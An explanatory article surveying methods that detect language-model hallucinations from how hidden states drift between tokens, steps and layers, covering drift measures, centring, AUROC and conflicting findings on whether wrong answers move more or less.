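# Detecting Hallucinations from How a Language Model's Hidden States Move Between Steps

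## What is a hidden-state trajectory, and what counts as a hallucination along it?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Some of what it writes is false, and the false parts usually read as smoothly as the true ones. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines a hallucination as content that is fluent and grammatical but factually wrong or unsupported by outside evidence.

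One way to catch hallucinations is to check the finished text against an encyclopaedia or a search engine, and another is to look inside the model. For every piece of text it handles, the model computes long lists of numbers, or vectors, called hidden states. Some detectors track how these vectors change from one sentence to the next and treat certain movements as signs of error. The sequence of vectors they track is called a hidden-state trajectory.

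### Tokens, layers and two axes

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, often three or four characters long. *What are Models Thinking about?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model processes them. The model first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from the earlier tokens, and a small network then transforms the result. The model uses the top layer's output for the latest token to compute a probability for every possible next token. One run from input to probabilities is called a forward pass. The model then picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again.

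A hidden state is the vector that one layer computes for one token. A piece of text therefore produces a grid of hidden states, with a column for each token and a row for each layer. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) records grids of 32 layers by 96 tokens, with 4,096 numbers in each cell, which comes to about 25 megabytes for a passage of perhaps seventy words. A hidden state depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so a single forward pass over the finished text recovers the whole grid, and nobody has to collect it while the model is writing. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) extracts its hidden states this way, with 29 or 33 vectors per token, including the embedding, depending on the model.

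A path can follow either axis of the grid, and *Hallucination Basins* (2026) describes both kinds. A layer trajectory follows a single token from its embedding up to the top layer. The other kind runs along the time axis, following the top-layer state from one token to the next in the order the model wrote them. "Trajectory" without a qualifier means this second kind, and the detectors covered here work mainly along the time axis. Attention carries information from earlier tokens forward, so each point on this path reflects the whole text so far, including the newest token.

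A single token is a small unit for following an argument, so many detectors work with steps, where a step is a sentence or a line of reasoning. The model has no vectors for steps, so researchers must choose how to build them. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, treat each sentence as a step and build its vector from the hidden states of its tokens at one layer. They argue that a plain average of these states favours what the early tokens contribute. Suppose that each token's state is the previous state plus whatever the new token contributed. In a step of four tokens, the first contribution is then present in all four states and the last in only one, so the average gives the four contributions weights of 1, 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and a mistake at the end of the sentence has little effect on it. They therefore weight later tokens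 more heavily, the last one about 2.7 times as much as the first. With one vector per step, researchers can measure drift, the change between neighbouring steps.

### Three things called hallucination

Papers on these detectors use the word "hallucination" for at least three different faults: a false factual claim, a wrong step of reasoning, and a wrong final answer. They often occur together, but they need not. Suppose someone asks a model whether a bat is a mammal, and the model writes this reasoning trace, the intermediate text before an answer:

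1. Bats are blind.
2. All mammals are warm-blooded.
3. Bats are warm-blooded, so bats are mammals.
4. The answer is yes.

A fact-checker would mark step 1 as wrong, since bats can see. Someone checking the logic would mark step 3, because everything it states is true but the conclusion doesn't follow: birds are warm-blooded too. Someone grading the final answer would find no error. However, the same inference leads to a wrong answer when the animal is a pigeon.

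Correct answers reached through a wrong step are common on hard problems. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, asked experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics to find the earliest wrong step in solutions written by open models. Of the solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on grade-school problems, compared with 51.8% on the hardest olympiad set. Newer models also make such errors. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions to difficult physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of these, 130 were right throughout, 83 ended in a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer through a false step.

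Both groups label only the first error because the steps after it are hard to judge. If a solution computes x = 2 where it should have x = 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but use the wrong number. Yeadon and colleagues define the first error as the earliest step that asserts something false, whether it misstates the question, gets the physics or mathematics wrong, or misreports an earlier part of the trace. Trying an approach and dropping it does not count. The study had one set of labels from physicists and another from a debate between two language models. The two sets agreed on whether a trace contained an error 79.3% of the time, but where both named a step, they named the same one in only 51.4% of cases. Labels like these limit how much we can trust a detector that claims to find the exact step.

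The choice of label also changes how common hallucination appears to be. In the traces that Lu and colleagues collected from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 38.8% of the steps were wrong but 73.5% of the final answers were. They also add a running label for whether the trace has gone astray so far, which can switch off again if the model corrects itself. At the last step, this label must agree with whether the final answer is correct, and they discard any trace where it does not. The bat trace would therefore have to count as sound by its end. This convention is defensible, but it makes the running label partly a label of the answer.

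### AUROC

Most of these studies report their results as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). A detector gives each case a score, with higher scores meaning greater suspicion of hallucination. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one.

Suppose a detector gives three hallucinated answers scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two correct answers scores of 0.5 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a hallucinated answer with a correct one. The hallucinated answer has the higher score in five of them, all except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing would give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect detector would have an AUROC of 1.

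AUROC measures only ranking, so it does not depend on the threshold for raising an alarm. This makes it convenient for comparing methods, but it means a user cannot work out from it how many alarms will be false. An AUROC for steps is not comparable with one for answers. On the Llama traces, Lu and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.88 for identifying wrong steps and 0.73 for judging, from the end of the trace, whether the outcome was wrong.

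### Two earlier approaches

The older way to use hidden states is to read just one. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) fed a language model 6,084 short statements, such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba", and recorded the final token's hidden state at one layer. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that takes this vector as input and leaves the language model unchanged, to tell true statements from false ones. To keep the probe from just learning a subject, they trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth. At the best layer, it was right 71% of the time for one model and 83% for another. On 245 sentences written by the first model, a probe on the last layer had an AUROC of 0.76 but an accuracy of only 62%, because it classified most plausible sentences as true. Raising the threshold brought the accuracy to about 71%. *Prompt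 Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) uses an even simpler probe as its baseline, which converts a weighted sum of the numbers in one hidden state into a probability that the answer is a hallucination.

These results have not generalized well. *Truth is Universal* (2024) cites work by Levinstein and Herrmann in which the 2023 probe failed to carry over from affirmative statements to negated ones. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) repeated the original experiment and got similar figures. But when they trained and tested the probe on the models' own answers to trivia questions, average accuracy fell to between 55% and 60%. They deliberately made this test hard by keeping only questions that the model answered correctly about half the time.

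A more basic difficulty with long outputs is that one vector yields only one verdict, which cannot identify the false sentence in a twelve-sentence answer. *HD-NDEs* (2025) argues on similar grounds that a detector needs the hidden states of the whole sequence and not just the last. Azaria and Mitchell anticipated the problem. They wrote that the activations in a longer response may reflect both correct and incorrect material, and suggested subtracting the values recorded after the previous statement from the current ones. This is the idea of drift, though they did not test it.

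The other earlier approach ignores hidden states and asks the model the same question several times. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question and grouped together answers that implied each other. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over these groups. The simplest version adds up −p log p over the groups, where p is the share of answers in each group. With natural logarithms, ten answers with the same meaning give 0, a seven-to-three split gives 0.61, and an even split between two groups gives 0.69. High values suggest that the model is making something up, since its answer depends on chance. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, the method averaged an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.687 for a probe on the final hidden state.

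Sampling takes a lot of computation. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) points out that the method needs several complete answers, and then a number of comparisons that grows with the square of the number of answers. It therefore cannot run in the single pass that produces the text. Long passages take even more computation. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues had to split the text into separate claims, generate questions that each claim would answer, and sample fresh answers to every question. Sampling also misses errors that a model makes consistently, because a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has a semantic entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the method for arbitrary errors, not for ones that a model has learned and repeats.

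Trajectory methods try to get around both sets of limits by reading many hidden states in one pass and scoring each step. A simple probe can also do this. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) applied one to every token of long factual texts to catch invented names, dates and citations as they appeared. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. The probe locates errors during generation without measuring movement between hidden states. A trajectory method therefore has to outperform this kind of probe, not just the 2023 original, before we can attribute its performance to movement.

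### Who can read the hidden states

Every method that uses hidden states needs access to the model's internals. Anyone can get that access for a model whose weights are public, which is why so much of the evidence comes from fairly small Llama and Qwen models. A company that offers its model only through an online interface returns text but not hidden states, which Lu and colleagues list among the limitations of their method. For example, an outsider can grade each line of the physics traces that Yeadon and colleagues collected, but cannot plot their trajectories. The simplest version of semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs only the text of the answers.

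When a model's hidden states are unavailable, those of a second, open model can partly substitute for them. *Two-Token Features and Small-Large Ensembles for VLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) runs text from an undisclosed model through an open one and reads the open model's hidden states. Obeso and colleagues also found that probes built on one model can detect hallucinations in the output of others. This may be good enough for spotting an invented citation. But these hidden states record how the second model processes the text, so a jump in them is at best indirect evidence about what happened inside the model that wrote it.

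## How is drift between neighbouring steps measured?

A drift score comes at the end of a short computation. Researchers split the text into steps, pick a layer, combine each step's hidden states into one vector, sometimes rescale it, and compare it with its neighbour. Every stage involves a choice that can change the score while the text stays the same. Take this trace, in which every step is correct:

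1. The train covers 120 kilometres between three and five o'clock.
2. So the journey takes two hours.
3. v = 120/2 = 60
4. The train's average speed is 60 km/h.

### From text to step vectors

A program that splits at line breaks finds four steps here. One that splits at full stops finds three, because line 3 has no full stop and runs into line 4. *TRACES* (2026), which tags reasoning steps in order to stop a model early, lists the ways of splitting in use: at sentences, paragraph breaks or special marker tokens, by the model's own uncertainty, or with a second model. It finds no agreed definition of a step. Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, use a benchmark's own step boundaries where it has them and otherwise split at line breaks and sentence ends. Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Traces*, cut the trace into blocks of 500 tokens, regardless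 of grammar. They had tried line breaks, but segment sizes varied so much between models that the models were hard to compare. Equal blocks solve that problem, but each is several hundred words long, which is too long to show which sentence is false.

Methods also differ in which layers they use. Alvarez and Baheri use the last one. Lu and colleagues found that their probe worked best on middle layers, though the differences were fairly small. Vilas and colleagues compute their measures at every layer and average the results. Only the embedding layer, at the bottom, is clearly a bad choice, since a token's embedding depends on which token it is and not on the context. Drift there mostly reflects the difference between one word and the next, so Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, leave that layer out.

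Layers also differ in scale. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averaged the vectors of each word type, then averaged the results over all types. The length of this overall average grew from 35 to 379 across the layers of GPT-2, a small older model. A movement of length 10 is therefore large in that model's early layers but small in its late ones, and a plain average of movement lengths across layers mostly reflects the late ones.

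Most of these studies combine a step's hidden states by taking their mean. The simplest alternative is to keep only the last token's state, since attention has already brought information from the rest of the step into it. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) compared how well the two methods find the step at which an AI agent's task failed. With the model Qwen3.5-9B, the mean identified the right step in 39% of cases on one test set, compared with 29% for the last token, but both scored 21% on another set. The paper's explanation for the gap is that the last token's state mostly reflects what comes next. Lu and colleagues use a weighted average, which lies between the two methods.

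A running average of the hidden states over all the text so far measures drift poorly because it moves less and less as the text grows, which Lu and colleagues call saturation. If all steps are equally long, the twentieth makes up only a twentieth of the average. On their Llama traces, replacing their own step vectors with this average lowered the AUROC for wrong steps from 0.88 to 0.82.

Finally, some researchers divide each step vector by its length, so that only its direction remains. Lu and colleagues do this before applying their probe.

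### Four ways to compare neighbours

Write hₜ for the vector of step t, and |h| for the length of a vector. The most familiar comparison is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

Here a·b is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity.

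The other three measures start from the displacement, dₜ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁:

- **Displacement length**, |dₜ|, is how far the path moved in one step.
- **Second difference**, |dₜ − dₜ₋₁| = |hₜ − 2hₜ₋₁ + hₜ₋₂|, is how much the movement itself changed. Some papers call it acceleration.
- **Direction cosine**, cos(dₜ, dₜ₋₁), is whether the path kept its direction.

Alvarez and Baheri project the step vectors onto a few directions that they choose using labelled examples, then compute all three measures. To see how the measures differ, suppose that four paths start at (10, 0, 0), move to (10, 1, 0), and then diverge.

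| Third point | Cosine of last two points | Displacement length | Second difference | Direction cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2, 0), straight on | 0.995 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (10, 4, 0), speeding up | 0.961 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| (10, 1, 1), turning | 0.995 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| (10, 0, 0), doubling back | 0.995 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Displacement length separates the path that speeds up from the other three, which all get the same score. The second difference separates the steady path from the rest, but doesn't distinguish speeding up from doubling back. The direction cosine does, but it doesn't detect a change of speed along a straight line. The cosine between the points themselves is little better than displacement length here. It ignores size, so a move from (10, 1, 0) to (20, 2, 0) has a cosine of 1 even though its displacement length is about 10. Normalising the vectors first removes this difference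 between the two measures, because the displacement length between vectors of length 1 is √(2 − 2cos).

The second difference can also be read as a forecast error. If the hidden state repeated its last movement, it would arrive at 2hₜ₋₁ − hₜ₋₂, and the second difference is the distance from there to its actual position. Barenholtz (2026), in *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs*, used a similar measure. He fitted a straight line to GPT-2's hidden states for the previous three words of a story, extended it by one word, and measured how far the actual hidden state was from that forecast. This forecast error had a correlation of only 0.16 with displacement length. People read slightly faster where the displacement was long and slightly slower where the forecast error was large. The effects were small and concern human reading times rather than model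 errors, but they are good evidence that how far a hidden state moves is different from how far it departs from its previous course.

A direction cosine is meaningful only relative to the value expected by chance. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Barenholtz gives an expected cosine of about 0.03, ignoring the sign, for random vectors in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. A direction cosine near 0 is therefore what two unrelated movements would produce, and isn't evidence of a sharp turn. If the step vectors scatter at random around a fixed centre, the cosine averages about −0.5, because a point far from the centre is usually followed by one closer in. Even a clearly negative value can therefore come from ordinary variation between sentences.

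Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, combine turning and scale into one number, Menger curvature. It is 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle through three successive points. If the angle stays the same, larger movements give a lower curvature. For example, the turning path in the table has a curvature of 1.41, and the same path drawn ten times larger has a curvature of 0.141.

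Cosine similarity falls as movement grows, so its sign must be reversed before it is compared with a distance. Furuya and Tanimura used the average movement between neighbouring tokens to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. On grade-school mathematics with Qwen3-8B, displacement length had an AUROC of 0.82, while cosine similarity had one of 0.16. They conclude that the signal lies mainly in the size of the movement and not in its direction. But if their score was the similarity itself, as they describe it, reversing its sign turns 0.16 into 0.84, slightly above the 0.82 for length. On harder problems with a smaller Qwen3 model, the same reversal turns 0.33 into 0.67, against 0.72 for length.

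### Why raw cosines are close to 1

Centring, which subtracts the average over many ordinary steps from each step vector, can greatly change the measured drift between neighbouring steps. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a dot product of 100 and each has length √101, so their cosine is 100/101, or about 0.990, which indicates almost no drift. If the average is (10, 0, 0), the centred vectors are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Their cosine is 0, which indicates a right-angled turn between the same two steps.

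The cosine is high because the first coordinate is large and the same in both vectors, so it outweighs the two coordinates in which they differ. Hidden states are similar in that they point in a narrow range of directions, a property called anisotropy. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) follows earlier work by Ethayarajh in defining anisotropy as the average cosine similarity between the states of randomly chosen tokens. It found that a few coordinates, which it calls rogue dimensions, contribute most of that similarity.

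Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, measured this crowding in averaged hidden states, which are similar to the step vectors discussed here. They paired 10,000 random programs and computed the cosine between the two averaged states in each pair. Depending on the layer, the average cosine was between 0.74 and 0.97 for CodeLlama-7B and between 0.84 and 0.95 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Without crowding, it would have been near 0. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) likewise found that the similarities typical of such models would be very unlikely among vectors spread evenly across all directions.

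To estimate how much crowding to expect, suppose that every vector is a common centre plus its own deviation, that the deviations are perpendicular to the centre and to each other, and that each is s times as long as the centre. The cosine between any two vectors is then 1/(1 + s²). In the example s is 0.1, which gives 0.990 and somewhat exaggerates the crowding. *Attention Mean Fields* found a ratio of about 0.3 in GPT-2's last layer, which would give 0.92, and of 0.6 to 0.7 in the deeper layers of Gemma-2, which would give roughly 0.7.

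A narrow range of cosines would barely affect AUROC if the ranking stayed the same, but centring can also change the ranking. For example, a move from (10, 3, 0) to (10, 5, 0) has a raw cosine of 0.985, lower than the 0.990 of the pair above, so it seems to have drifted more. After centring, its two vectors point in the same direction and differ only in length, so their cosine is 1, while the vectors of the first pair are at right angles.

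The result also depends on which mean one subtracts. Diera and colleagues use the mean of all the texts they compare. In the upper-bound version of their method, Alvarez and Baheri use the mean of the correct steps in the same trace, which requires labels that a new trace doesn't have. The mean of the whole trace needs no labels but causes a problem in short texts. If the trace consists only of (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), its mean is (10, 0.5, 0.5), and the centred vectors are opposites with a cosine of −1, whereas the earlier calculations gave 0.990 and 0 for the same two steps. Centring also doesn't correct for a rogue dimension that varies widely from step to step, because subtracting a constant leaves the variation unchanged.

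The three measures built on displacements don't depend on the choice of mean, because subtracting the same vector from every step doesn't change the differences between steps. In the example, the displacement length is 1.41 both before and after the subtraction. A displacement also removes anything else that two neighbouring steps have in common, including much of the subject and the language.

Zhou and colleagues tested this by having several open models read 30 logical arguments that GPT-5 had written out on 20 topics and in four languages. In the smallest Qwen3 model, step vectors were more similar between texts in the same language (average cosine 0.85) than between texts with the same logical structure (0.26). Displacements were more similar between texts with the same logic (0.17) than between texts in the same language (0.08). Shuffling the sentences barely changed the similarity of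 the step vectors but reduced that of the displacements to between 0.02 and 0.04. The researchers take this as evidence that displacements track logic. However, displacements may simply reflect the order of sentence types, which texts built on one logical template also share and which shuffling also destroys. None of the comparisons was between correct and incorrect reasoning.

### Drift without error

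In the train example, the largest movement may well come between steps 2 and 3, where the text changes from prose to a formula, even though there is no error there. If the language of a text can dominate its step vectors, switching from English to algebra or changing topic is likely to move them too. Alvarez and Baheri list topic, syntax and answer length among the influences their method has to suppress.

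Hidden states move unevenly even in uniform prose. In *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics*, He, Homan and Hinzen (2026) ran ordinary stories through a language model and found that its token trajectory straightens at the end of a sentence and then makes larger movements. A detector that compares single tokens will register these jumps at every full stop. One that averages over sentences will smooth them out, unless the splitter misplaces a boundary and attaches the start of one sentence to the end of another.

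Step length matters because an average over few tokens is noisier than an average over many. If the tokens' states varied independently around a fixed mean, two neighbouring five-token steps would lie about three times as far apart as two fifty-token steps, even with no difference in meaning. Neighbouring tokens share much of their context, so the real effect is probably smaller, but length can still distort comparisons badly. Diera and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5-Coder, the similarity between English descriptions and programs in a given language followed the programs' average length, with a rank correlation as high as 0.96 in some layers. They therefore compared only texts of similar length.

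A step's position also affects how far the hidden states move. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) found that the hidden states for successive steps occupy separate regions, which become easier to tell apart in deeper layers. Some movement from the second step to the third is therefore normal, and its size depends on the layer.

Low drift doesn't guarantee quality either. The forum post *Hidden-State Signals in Iterative LLM Repair* compared a small Qwen model's hidden states every 50 tokens as the model tried to fix a faulty program. Cosine similarity was high both when the model had settled on a working solution and when it was stuck in a loop.

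### From step scores to one score

To judge a whole text, a detector has to reduce its list of step scores to one number. Suppose five steps have drifts of 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1. The mean is 0.2 and the maximum is 0.6. If the same spike occurs among fifty steps, the mean falls to 0.11 but the maximum is still 0.6. The maximum is therefore better for detecting a single spike, while the mean suits errors that disturb many steps.

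The maximum has the opposite problem with length, because every extra step is another chance of a false alarm. If each step in a correct text has a 2% chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, a 20-step text triggers a false alarm 33% of the time and a 100-step text 87% of the time.

A third rule reports the first step whose score reaches a threshold. Alvarez and Baheri apply it to probabilities that a classifier computes for each step, with a default threshold of 0.5. If no step reaches the threshold, the text counts as free of hallucination. This yes-or-no verdict is the same as the one from the maximum score, so the rule raises just as many false alarms. It also gives the location of the suspected error, but an early false alarm will hide a real error later in the text. One of the classifier's features averages the squared displacement length and second difference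 over three steps, which damps isolated jumps.

Summarising a sequence of drifts with statistics such as the mean or maximum discards the order and shape of the movement. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured the effect on detection in a related setting, where drift is the change in attention from one layer to the next. With the full sequence of drifts, the detector had an AUROC of 0.88. Replacing the sequence with its mean, maximum and standard deviation lowered the AUROC by about 0.07, and keeping only the maximum lowered it by about 0.15. The loss may be smaller for drift between steps.

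Vilas and colleagues summarise the whole path with three measures. Net change is the distance from the first block to the last, divided by the number of blocks. Cumulative change adds up the lengths of all displacements. On the doubling-back path in the table, the cumulative change is 2 and the net change is 0. Aligned change is the average cosine between each displacement and the line from start to finish, so it can be computed only once the trace is complete. All three depend on the length of the text. Cumulative change grows with every block. If the displacements are equally long and mutually perpendicular, aligned change is 1 divided by the square root of their number, which gives 0.5 for four displacements and 0.1 for a hundred.

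## Do wrong answers move more than right ones, or less?

In some published studies, hidden states move more when a model gets an answer wrong, and in others they move less. A detector that assumes the wrong pattern ranks outputs worse than random guessing would.

Most of these studies measure how well a score distinguishes correct outputs from wrong ones. An AUROC above 0.5 then means correct outputs tend to score higher, and one below 0.5 means wrong outputs do.

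### Less movement in total, more progress

Even the three measures that Vilas and colleagues compute from 500-token blocks differ in sign. They tested three open reasoning models, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus and Qwen3-14B, on 198 graduate-level science questions, 30 problems from AIME 2025 (a mathematics competition) and 180 route-planning problems. They had each model write five traces per problem and counted a trace as correct if its final answer was correct.

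Wrong traces had more cumulative change than correct ones, but less net change and less aligned change. The three measures' rank correlations with accuracy were −0.38, 0.28 and 0.32 respectively. With the sign of cumulative change reversed, their average AUROCs were 0.74, 0.71 and 0.73. The AUROCs varied widely between settings. All three exceeded 0.90 for Qwen3 on AIME, but they were between 0.67 and 0.69 for the R1 model on science questions. Vilas and colleagues conclude that a wrong trace wanders, moving more in total but making less progress towards its end point.

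They also used the measures to choose among sampled answers. The usual method is to sample five answers and take a majority vote. Their procedure samples one answer at a time and accepts the first whose trace passes a threshold, which they set using the known answers to 30% of the problems. If no trace passes, it takes the majority vote. On average, this used 48% fewer tokens and raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, though the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 14.1.

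Token use fell in every setting, but the gains in accuracy are less certain. The largest gain was for Qwen3 on AIME, where accuracy rose from 70% to 84.1%, but taking the shortest of the five answers gave 80%. The 70% and 84.1% also seem to come from different sets of problems: 70% is 21 out of 30, while 84.1% matches 53 out of 63, the total number of problems in three test splits of 21.

### More movement per token, in some models

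Furuya and Tanimura measure movement between neighbouring tokens and find that correct traces move more. Their score, called StALT, is

StALT = average over t of Σₗ w(t, l) · |h(t, l) − h(t−1, l)|

where h(t, l) is the hidden state of token t at layer l. The weights w(t, l) add up to 1 for each token and are proportional to exp(|h(t, l) − h(t, l−1)|), so they favour the layers that change the token's vector most. Because the weights grow exponentially, one layer can take nearly all of the total. That seems to be what happens in the Qwen3 models. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, the AUROC stayed at 0.7416 whether the formula picked a single layer outright or used weights with a temperature ten times higher than the standard one.

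The table gives AUROCs for plain token movement (averaged equally over layers), StALT, and the number of tokens (negated so that shorter traces score higher). MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test that Furuya and Tanimura divided into science and engineering (STEM) subjects and others such as history and law.

| Model | Movement, MATH-500 | StALT, MATH-500 | Shortness, MATH-500 | Movement, STEM | Movement, non-STEM |
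|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

The first five models write long reasoning traces before they answer, and the last two do not. In those two, wrong answers show more plain movement than right ones on MATH-500, the reverse of the pattern in the other five. The same happens on grade-school problems, with AUROCs of 0.33 and 0.39. The effect is also clearly strongest in the Qwen3 family, where Furuya and Tanimura first noticed it.

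They interpret the movement as a trace of active reasoning, which would explain why it is less informative on subjects that depend on recall. Their experiments with Qwen3-4B partly support this. On mathematics problems with whole-number answers, switching on the model's thinking mode raised both StALT and accuracy. On graduate-level science questions, StALT was highest with thinking switched off, although accuracy was lower. Fine-tuning the model on worked solutions to the mathematics problems slightly improved its accuracy on them but steadily lowered StALT. Putting part of a solution in the prompt also raised accuracy, and StALT fell for both correct and wrong answers. Correct answers can therefore show more movement than wrong ones within one setting, even when a change that improves accuracy reduces movement overall.

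### Spread and movement across layers

*D2HScore* (Ding, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also associates hallucination with less movement, but neither of its two scores measures drift between steps. The first, dispersion, is the average distance of an answer's token states from their common centre, computed at each layer and then averaged over the layers. It ignores token order, so shuffling the states can change how far they move from one token to the next without changing their dispersion. Even when two paths move equally far, their dispersions can differ. On a line, the paths 0, 1, 2, 3 and 0, 1, 0, 1 both move by 1 at each step, but their dispersions are 1 and 0.5.

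Their second measure, which they call drift, is how far an average hidden state moves from one layer to the next. At each layer, they average over the tokens that receive the most attention from the final token. For Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school mathematics, hallucinated answers scored lower on both measures, with AUROCs of 0.74 for dispersion and 0.76 for drift. A combination of the two had AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.74 for four other models on the same problems.

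The combined score reached 0.98 for a distilled reasoning model on a reading-comprehension test, but the entropy of the model's token probabilities alone reached 0.93. Ding and colleagues limited all outputs to 1,024 tokens and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. A reasoning trace cut off before it reached an answer would count as a hallucination, so the score may partly reflect whether the model finished.

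Furuya and Tanimura also measured movement across layers for Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school mathematics, but they got the opposite result. Wrong answers moved more, with an AUROC of 0.38. One difference is when the two papers average. Ding and colleagues average the selected tokens and then measure how far the average moves, whereas Furuya and Tanimura measure how far each token moves and then average those lengths. If one token moves by +1 and another by −1, the first method gives 0 and the second gives 1. The choice of tokens and the prompts may also matter, and neither paper separates these effects.

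### Hallucinated objects that drift more

The clearest evidence that hidden states move more along the time axis during hallucinations comes from models that describe images. In *Dynamic Alignment Compensation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had LLaVA-1.5 caption photographs from a dataset with labelled objects. They compared tokens naming objects that were in the picture with tokens naming objects that were not. Comparing only object names removes much of the variation between kinds of words.

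Yu and colleagues turn each hidden state into positive numbers that add up to 1, using an exponential function called softmax. They then compare neighbouring tokens by Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is 0 when they are identical. Hallucinated object tokens diverged more from the token before them, mainly in the middle and later layers. Yu and colleagues report average curves but no AUROC, so it is unclear how well the divergence would identify an individual hallucination. The softmax also makes the measure depend heavily on a few large coordinates, because a coordinate that exceeds another by 5 receives about 148 times its weight.

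When the divergence between neighbouring tokens passes a threshold, their correction method moves the new state 30% of the way back towards the previous one. A second component adjusts states that change sharply between layers. Together, they cut the share of captions naming an absent object from 47.6% to 28.2%. The captions also became shorter and mentioned fewer of the objects actually present, with recall falling from 80.6% to 72.0%. Shorter captions alone don't explain the improvement, since hallucinated mentions per 100 tokens fell from 1.12 to 0.58. But Yu and colleagues tested the two components separately only on a general benchmark, so the caption results don't show how much of the improvement came from limiting movement between tokens.

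A similar pattern appears in text-only reasoning. Sun et al., in *Mechanistic Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, use a model's internals to score how deeply it reasons at each step. They find that early fluctuations in this score are typical of hallucinated reasoning. Their result concerns changes in the score, not the distance between step vectors.

The main results differ in several respects besides direction:

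| Study | Measure | Compared between | Wrong outputs have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vilas and colleagues | Sum of movements | 500-token blocks | More |
| Vilas and colleagues | Start-to-end distance per block | 500-token blocks | Less |
| Furuya and Tanimura | Average movement, Qwen3 | Tokens | Less |
| Furuya and Tanimura | Average movement, models without long traces, mathematics | Tokens | More |
| Ding and colleagues | Movement of an average over key tokens | Layers | Less |
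| Yu and colleagues | Divergence at object names | Tokens | More |

### Trace length

Differences in trace length could explain much of the disagreement. In the models that Furuya and Tanimura tested on mathematics, correct traces tended to be shorter, and length alone predicted correctness about as well as StALT did. Shorter traces would also produce all three differences that Vilas and colleagues found. Suppose every movement between blocks has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others, and correct traces have 10 blocks while wrong ones have 20.

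| Measure | 10 blocks | 20 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative change | 9 | 19 |
| Net change | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Aligned change | 0.33 | 0.23 |

Both traces move in the same way, but the shorter one has less cumulative change, more net change and more aligned change. Vilas and colleagues divide net change by the number of blocks to control for length. This overcorrects in this example, because the distance from start to end grows only with the square root of the number of movements.

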